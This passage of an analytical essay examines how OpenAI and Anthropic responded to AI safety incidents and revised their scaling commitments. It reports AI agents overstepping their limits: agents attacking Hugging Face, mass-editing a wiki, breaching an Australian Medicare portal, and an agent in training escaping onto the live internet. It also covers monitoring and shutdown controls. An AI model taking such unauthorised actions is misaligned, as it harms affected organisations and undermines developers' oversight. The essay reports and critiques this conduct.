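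Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the failures happened because the company's security controls were inadequate and its models had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts agree that the controls were inadequate, and think basic precautions would have prevented many of these incidents. The second explanation is odd coming from OpenAI, which has expected AI to become enormously capable since the company was founded. Believing in AGI evidently didn't ensure that its staff built the defences their current models needed.

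OpenAI treated some of its agents' misbehaviour less urgently than the attack on Hugging Face. From mid-May its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki about coding. The company did not disclose the edits until outside researchers documented them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it had treated misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) "largely as a research question", to be written up in technical publications. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach, for which it had established procedures, and considered the wiki edits similar to behaviour it had already reported. Reuters, however, reported that OpenAI had learned of the problem weeks earlier and stayed quiet while facing criticism over Hugging Face.

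Both explanations could be true. The first is more relevant here, because a strong interest in future danger could produce it. A researcher who wants to know what far more capable systems might do would see an agent taking over a wiki as a valuable observation, but the people who run the wiki have to repair the damage and would want to be told about it.

### Eighty-three days

A similar incident seems to have involved a more sensitive target. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from nearly 100 pages of correspondence that the government later released.

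OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company apparently didn't know sooner because it had not been looking. It emailed Services Australia, the affected agency, on 10 September, another 29 days later. The second delay is harder to excuse because the company already knew about the breach, even if staff needed some of that time to check what the agent had done.

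OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public and reported a "security vulnerability", as a researcher might after finding a hole in someone else's website. It did disclose that its own model had found and used the vulnerability, and it offered to brief the agency. Australia was also slow. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

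Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and, as AP (2026) reported, rebuked OpenAI for taking so long to reveal it. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical records. The limited harm may explain why nobody at OpenAI hurried, but it doesn't justify the delay, because the agency was better placed than OpenAI to judge how serious the breach was.

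A week before Albanese spoke, OpenAI had set itself deadlines for reporting such cases to the public. It gave itself six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other organisations, as the Medicare breach did, can take longer, so it is unclear whether the deadlines would have required OpenAI to tell Australia any sooner.

### Two pauses

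OpenAI was much quicker to slow down its own research. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. Its response included more testing and a halt to internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI pointed out that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

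On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons it gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) were almost entirely technical. It needed to separate its test environments from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI says this involved "great cost and delays". The new monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

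The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a way onto the live internet and used a public chatbot. There are no reports that this hurt anyone. OpenAI had written a safety case for the training, which is an evidence-based argument that the work was safe enough to go ahead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Because that assumption was false, OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models.

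Of everything OpenAI did in these cases, this comes closest to good practice. The company had written down what it was relying on, and when that failed, it stopped without waiting for someone to get hurt. The pause lasted until 1 October. Three days earlier, OpenAI had written in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

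Public pressure may also have contributed. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision to halt development came on the 25th, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. If the failed assumption was reason enough to stop everything, it is unclear why the rest of the work continued for several days. Perhaps engineers needed the time to find out how far the problem extended, or perhaps a week of bad headlines, including Albanese's, settled an argument inside the company. Washington did not force the decision, since President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

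The pauses slowed OpenAI in a close race. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Altman and Brockman say that stopping put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage and argue for rules that would bind every developer. The argument about rivals is familiar, but it is more credible here because OpenAI made it after stopping on its own.

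When OpenAI restarted, it kept its models off the internet during training and installed a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. They are good evidence that the company learned something about containing its agents, because they will keep slowing its research long after the press coverage ends.

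Some of OpenAI's safety staff were more critical. At the start of October the company fired three employees, who told NPR that it had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, quit at about the same time. At the end of the month twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause in place until there was independent oversight (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026), although OpenAI says the September pause had ended four weeks earlier.

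### What the companies were quick to act on

| Incident | First decisive step | What it cost | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Began withdrawing the update after four days | Little | Good test results had misled the company |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Stopped text replies after 16 hours | Little | A faulty update |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | Announced a block on X after about two weeks | Limits on a popular feature | Users' misuse; the law |
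| Medicare breach, June 2026 | Told the agency after 83 days | Embarrassment | Unclear |
| Astra's hacking ability, August 2026 | Slowed development before any known harm from the model | Delayed research | Could not rule out the danger |
| Agent on the internet, September 2026 | Stopped the run, then all similar work within days | Eleven days of frontier training | A safety assumption had failed |

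How quickly a company responds is a poor guide to what it cares about. The two quickest reversals required little sacrifice and followed a public outcry. OpenAI gave up much more in responding to Astra and to the agent that got onto the internet, and both cases involved dangers its staff had been writing about for years.

The difference in how much proof OpenAI required is more informative. It released the GPT-4o update because nobody had shown that it was harmful, but it slowed Astra because nobody could show that it was safe. The critics would expect this from people who are preoccupied with catastrophe and careless about ordinary users. The defenders of conviction would expect it too, since fear of a particular danger made the company cautious about that danger.

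But a company with no ideology might have done the same. A model that can break into well-defended systems could do far more damage than a flattering one, so it makes sense to hold it back at a lower probability of harm. It is also easier to test whether a model can hack than to confirm a vague sense that something is off. The two decisions were also 16 months apart, and in that time OpenAI apologised for one failure and had a much more serious one at Hugging Face. We would learn more from seeing how OpenAI responds the next time testers have vague doubts about a model that users love.

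Three sets of incidents can't show whether conviction makes developers more or less responsive, particularly when we know about them because they made headlines. Publicity brings pressure, so these cases probably make companies look more responsive than they are without it. Failures are also overrepresented, because a danger that a company noticed and quietly fixed rarely makes the news. Anthropic says that no incident prompted the training delay it announced in November 2026, so a search through accidents would have missed it.

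## How companies treated promises they had made in advance

AI companies have sometimes announced years in advance what they would do if their technology became dangerous. Such a promise sets the threshold for action when nothing is at stake, because no model is waiting for release and nobody knows yet whose project a strict rule will delay. When evidence of danger arrives, outsiders can compare the company's actions with its promise.

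Promises are cheap at that stage for the same reason. The test comes later, when keeping the promise would hurt.

When a company's models get close to a threshold it set in advance, the company can stop, add protections, change the rule, or leave the rule published and ignore it. Changing the rule is sometimes right, but if the company is learning from evidence, some changes should make its rules stricter. Good reasoners can't predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they would do so now. If outsiders can reliably predict that a company will relax each rule as its models approach the threshold, the rules never stated the company's real thresholds.

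### OpenAI's charter and its computing pledge

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

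Companies very rarely promise to give way to a competitor, but OpenAI did so in 2018. The promise was believable then because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell. It has since acquired investors and hundreds of millions of users, and would now lose far more by keeping the promise.

OpenAI itself also decides whether the clause applies. It would have to judge that a rival shares its values, cares about safety, is close to AGI and is ahead. Anthropic is the obvious candidate in 2026, but OpenAI could say that neither company is ahead, that AGI is more than two years away, or that Anthropic has the wrong values. Altman's complaint in October about people who "ascribe religious force" to AI models suggests that he would object to Anthropic's values. Because OpenAI can deny any of the four conditions, the promise will probably never bind it, even if the people who wrote it were sincere.

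OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when the directors who had dismissed Altman reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. The directors were trying to resolve a leadership crisis, so the episode hardly tested the company's charter.

The pledge OpenAI made in July 2023 was easier to check. The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI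 repeatedly turned down its requests.

The pledge covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the company could have kept it in full while using very little of its later computing power to do so. If a company starts with 100 units of computing power and triples its capacity every year, it has 8,100 units after four years, and the promised 20 units are about 0.25% of that total.

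OpenAI's handling of the pledge shows more about its priorities than about how it responds to evidence, because the pledge didn't depend on any test result. Faith in AGI is a poor explanation for the shortfall, since Sutskever and Leike, whose team went short of computers, believed in AGI as firmly as anyone at OpenAI. Demand for ChatGPT is a likelier cause, though Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman probably also hurt his team. OpenAI continued to employ alignment researchers, but it did not publicly revise the pledge, and outsiders learned what had happened mainly from people who had left.

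### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote down its promises in far more detail. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised that if a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, it would stop training or hold the model back unless the company could provide matching protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

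People have since disagreed about whether Anthropic promised to stop even if nobody else did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant quotes an early explanation of such commitments, under which a company will delay "if needed", and thinks it would be odd to add "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same explanation discussed escape clauses, and from October 2024 Anthropic's policy contained one in a footnote. The company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

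The policy had its first serious test in May 2025, with a model called Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not tell whether the model gave enough help with biological weapons to require the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, but it switched them on anyway. They included programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) describes the decision as a precaution and says that it could add the protections at reasonable cost. The company changed course on evidence that fell short of proof, as one would hope a company that takes risk seriously would do.

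Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had changed the rule so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. The company argued that the main danger from models at this level was large numbers of people misusing them, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no model's release depended on the protections.

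Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every revision since 2023. Apart from the complete rewrite in February 2026, these changes bear most on how strict the policy is:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, not automatically to stricter protections | Looser |
| October 2024 | A new threshold covers models that can significantly speed up AI research | Stricter |
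| October 2024 | Time-based full testing comes every six months, not every three | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic need not define the tests for the next safety level before its models reach the current one | Looser |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can demand outside review of its risk reports | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Faster research counts only if overall progress speeds up | Looser |
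| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Stricter |

The looser rules mostly cover when Anthropic must test or protect its models, while the stricter ones mostly cover disclosure and review. That was predictable, since disclosure is usually less burdensome. Still, a company that sets its first thresholds cautiously can expect to loosen more of them than it tightens. Anthropic says it chose self-copying as a threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. The choice complicates the wider debate, though, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment had said self-copying would make them worry more.

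### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic said its thresholds had been harder to use than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Anthropic also said that a single company might be unable to provide the protections that the most capable models would need, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that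 describes security against the best-equipped state hackers as "currently not possible".

Ambiguous test results are a weak reason to drop the promise, since Anthropic had responded to ambiguous results in May 2025 by switching on protections. But they help explain why its thresholds failed to persuade governments and other companies to act, which was one of the policy's original aims.

The point about impossible protections is more troubling, because a promise not to build something until the company can protect it becomes relevant when the company learns that it can't. Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined the future protections so loosely that it would always meet them. It deserves credit for rejecting that as contrary to the spirit of the policy, but it could also have accepted that the policy might one day require it to stop.

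Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused and the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, a lone pause would avert little harm and might even add some. That could well be true, but Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Announcing the change early was better than waiting until a model had crossed the line, but Anthropic was acting on a forecast about its competitors, not on evidence that its models were less dangerous than it had thought.

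Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. So it has promised to wait when doing so would do little harm to its competitive position or when everyone else is being careful. In a close race against careless rivals, it says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

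Anthropic took on new duties at the same time. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it thinks the industry is creating a high risk and goes ahead partly because others would create that risk anyway, it must compare itself with its competitors in the report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If that reason plays a major part in the decision, the board and the oversight trust must both approve the report. These rules come close to requiring the company to publish its estimate of how much harm a pause would avert, so that others can dispute it.

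Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred a flexible policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is a better argument for the old policy, because Odysseus asked his crew to tie him up knowing that he would want to change course when he heard the Sirens.

Some of Anthropic's critics nevertheless preferred that it break its commitment openly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that officially breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, particularly just before a release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both are right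 that candour is valuable, but it doesn't restore the promise people relied on. An engineer who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop can no longer point to that promise, as she could before February, and has to trust the judgement of whoever is in charge.

### Twice as fast

One of Anthropic's remaining thresholds concerns AI that helps build its successors. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

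Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company moving twice as fast must make two years' gains, a factor of 81, in one year. If computing power still triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more work researchers would have to do to triple the speed of discovery with the same computing power. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that speed depends on the square root of their product, the answer is nine times as much. Cotra, who works at the testing group METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, gives a range of four to nine times. She raises her own guess to about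 ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold.

METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated research was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few respondents and questions too coarse to be very informative.

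The next report came closer to the threshold. In August, Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reported. METR read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

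METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. However, METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold of 2. In May 2025, Anthropic had treated an uncertain result as a reason to act as if its model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026, it told the public that it was under the threshold, describing a figure of 1.97 as "less than two" and leaving out how unsure it was. The description was true, but a reader who knew the threshold would want to know how close the figure was. Anthropic did give METR the document that revealed what it had left out.

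On 5 November, the same day as that review, METR published its own estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on tasks with clear, checkable goals about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says its team had not expected substantial acceleration. If he is right about the team's expectations, the estimate is more credible than the same figure from people who had long predicted such acceleration.

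Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidence about how AI speeds up research would probably help anyone trying to speed it up, so a company worried about an AI race has a good reason to hide it, but a company protecting its trade secrets would hide it too.

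Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Early that week, it had said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, expecting a doubling is enough. But this basis also let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that its August report had been wrong.

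Ordinary self-interest may explain the correction. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a securities filing, so its lawyers have a strong reason to prefer "we have met it" to "not yet". If so, Anthropic made a clear statement because of the law, after failing to provide one in its August report.

Nine months before Anthropic admitted that it had crossed its threshold for dramatically faster AI research, it removed most of the consequences of doing so. Its 2025 policy required safeguards at that threshold, and the company had promised not to train or deploy models that crossed it without adequate protection. Under the 2026 policy, an outside expert must review the risk report if Anthropic has redacted it heavily, and the company must work on goals such as keeping complete records of its own AI development. Its promises to delay apply only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors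 are safe.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to adjust a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that falls just outside the written rule. If he is right, the written thresholds matter much less than the judgement of the people applying them.

### Six weeks in a close race

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment, and better security for the trained model, than it had, so it delayed the work by at least six weeks to improve both. *Anthropic CEO reveals training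 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company will wait longer if necessary. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

Here Anthropic changed course without a written promise that clearly required it to. But a company that delays by choice can also end the delay whenever it likes, and nobody outside could say that it had broken its word. This weakens the argument, which admirers could make, that the episode proves the old promise was unnecessary.

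Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the project's forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training can use six more weeks of discoveries when it starts.

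These claims are compatible. If Anthropic releases its next model six weeks late, it may lose customers to a rival during that time, even though AI progress as a whole has hardly slowed. We can judge how much Anthropic was willing to give up by its own losses, rather than by how much it delayed the danger. The benefit also depends on how it uses the time. Six weeks spent fixing a serious security weakness could be worth far more than the 2 or 3 days of delay alone.

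The 14-day wait might delay automation more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to impose, would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that restricting how a company uses its newest AI matters more than delaying the start of one training run.

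We don't know how much even the six-week delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another, Roger Dearnaley, replied to the wider suspicion about the delay by pointing out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. He suspects the company has become less worried about Chinese competitors catching up, and notes that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time in the autumn. If he is right, Anthropic was sincerely responding to risk, and could do so because the competition had eased.

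### Asking everyone to slow down

Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarizes that plan. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with outside evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would add mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, the waiting period and a government power to block training that poses an unacceptable risk.

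Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call. Their support is welcome but requires little of them, since a leader can favour a rule for everyone and carry on without slowing down until it exists. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter in favour of a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, and he launched xAI within months.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The charge has some merit, since large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones and Anthropic is one of the leaders. But the waiting period would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would affect the leaders first and give followers time to catch up. According to Lotz, Amodei also wants any federal law to be a minimum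 that states can exceed, whereas a company trying to write its own rules would normally prefer one weak national law. Even if Sacks were right about the motive, the plan might still reduce the danger.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have nearly the opposite complaint. They think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates with China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

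Amodei makes one new promise, in parentheses. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the 2023 policy, this promise has no threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what evidence would change his mind, and if he never changes it, the promise never requires Anthropic to stop.

### Whether safety has cost a company anything

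Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Critics sometimes say that no AI company has ever made a real sacrifice for safety.

His best example may be the oldest, Anthropic's decision in 2022 to use a working version of Claude for safety research before offering it to the public. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became the best-known AI chatbot. If Anthropic held back mainly for safety, the delay could be the most expensive precaution any AI company has taken. But nobody knew then how valuable being first would be, and Anthropic, barely a year old, may not have been ready to serve millions of people anyway.

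Some people who spoke to Amodei around that time, including Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away thinking that Anthropic would never release a model ahead of its competitors. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than the best rival models. Some of its staff have said that holding back was its strategy at the time, not a commitment. Because nothing was put in writing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic broke a promise or people misunderstood Amodei.

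The later examples are better documented. Anthropic said its May 2025 protections were affordable, so they are weak evidence of sacrifice. OpenAI sacrificed more with its pauses in August and September 2026. In November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which could directly cost it sales.

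So it is too strong to claim that AI companies have never sacrificed anything for safety, but no leading company has knowingly given up its place at the front. That doesn't prove bad faith on its own, because a company should sacrifice only as much for safety as the danger justifies. But according to Dearnaley, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%. At those odds, one would expect his company to make very large sacrifices, unless it thinks they would achieve little.

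Dearnaley shows how a sincere person could think that. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If stopping would hand the lead to a competitor, it would make a good outcome 20 percentage points less likely. The argument depends on that gap, which is Anthropic's own estimate of how much better it would do than a competitor. If the true figures were 70% and 69%, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome by only one point, and even a small chance that others would follow could justify it. No test of a model can measure the gap, and Anthropic's staff have a motive to overestimate it.

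The training delay will be a modest test of how Anthropic handles its own rules. If the company publishes the security and alignment standard that the next model has to meet before January, outsiders can see whether training starts because the company has met the standard or because the six weeks are up.

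## Why a company can act differently from what its staff believe

Some people who work on Anthropic's models think AI could soon kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Anthropic keeps building more capable models anyway. Critics attribute this to staff beliefs, such as belief in the promise of utopia. The main rival explanation is that money, competition and organisation determine what a company does, largely regardless of what its members believe.

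### A risk that no employee would choose

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025), a LessWrong essay, starts from a company that cares only about its finances. The company can't lose more than everything it has, so bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for it. Suppose it must either take a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose a fifth of its market share for certain. If the company is worth $100 billion and its value is proportional to its market share, the risky option costs it $10 billion on average and the safe option costs $20 billion. It therefore takes the risk, even though doing so would kill 800 million people on average.

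The employees would die too, but the essay describes several ways the company could gamble even if every one of them, knowing the facts, would rather lose the market share. None of these requires bad intent. Ordinary management can produce them by accident, and competition favours the companies that have them.

Hiring can bias a company's view of risk. Suppose people's estimates of the danger are scattered around the true figure of 10%, and only those who put it below 3% are comfortable taking a job there. Everyone at the company then sincerely underestimates the danger, and nobody has had to ignore any evidence.

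Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, commented that selective hiring is "very real" there. He said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and many who care a lot become stressed and leave. This confirms the selection effect that Leahy described. Gao also guesses, without giving figures, that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't see extinction from AGI as a serious possibility, and that probably a majority don't really take AGI itself seriously. If he is even roughly right, the believers Hao met were a minority, and OpenAI is pursuing AGI with a workforce that mostly lacks the faith she describes.

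Employees who do see a danger have a coordination problem. Suppose a project can't go ahead if 30 of its 100 engineers refuse to work on it, and 60 of them would privately like to stop it. If fewer than 30 refuse, the company replaces them and carries on. An engineer who expects only five colleagues to join her would lose her job without stopping the project, so she says nothing, and the other 59 reason the same way. Her refusal would still have a small effect, because replacing skilled people takes time. But f, the share of the harm that stopping would avert, is even smaller for one engineer than for one company.

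A company may also fail to recognise a danger because the facts needed to see it are spread across different teams. Gao says teams in any large company stop talking to each other unless somebody works at it, but he doubts that this explains much at OpenAI so far. The message board that one OpenAI team noticed before the attack on Hugging Face may be an exception. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, described a more deliberate restriction on sharing knowledge. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish.

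The essay presents these mechanisms as proof that a company could behave this way, but does not estimate how much each one matters. It allows that the forces inside AI companies might on balance favour responsible behaviour.

### What safety research gets rewarded for

Safety researchers are the employees most likely to notice a danger, so it matters what their employers reward. Gao says that OpenAI rewards people with promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, so an alignment project does much better if it also makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a model that people already use. He thinks much of the work called alignment is therefore about the current model and not about AGI.

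Gao has also written that judgement in company safety research is "extremely distorted". In his account, researchers have little incentive to ask how a method that works today might fail on a much more capable system. They come to see helping their company win as good in itself, which he thinks is especially common at Anthropic. They trust what they can observe far more than abstract arguments, and they overrate how much people inside the companies know compared with people outside.

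Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, once warned Henry Kissinger that people with access to secret information become unable to learn from anyone who lacks it, because they keep wondering what that person would say if they knew the secrets. AI companies have no official clearances, but an employee who has used an unreleased model for months may have similar trouble learning from outside critics.

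Gao's evidence is that typical staff often predict less AI progress, and fewer alarming alignment failures, than occur. A critic who thinks faith drives the companies would expect staff to predict too much progress. Someone replied to Gao that plenty of outsiders made the same mistakes, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did. So the errors may come from ordinary caution about big changes rather than from working at an AI company. Gao concedes that LessWrong also distorts people's judgement, in roughly the opposite direction, and recommends spending time in both places.

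A company could test his complaint by asking its safety researchers and a group of equally expert outsiders to predict how its next model will misbehave, then comparing both sets of predictions with what the model does.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's staff solved their coordination problem once, when they acted together against the nonprofit board that controlled the company. The board was supposed to put the mission first and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that the board remained committed to the mission.

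Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

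The staff had a strong financial motive to sign. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. But they also had other reasons to sign. Many liked Altman, the directors had barely explained themselves, and a sincere believer in the mission could have thought that wrecking OpenAI would hand AGI to somebody worse. Once most of their colleagues had signed, those who held out were also isolated.

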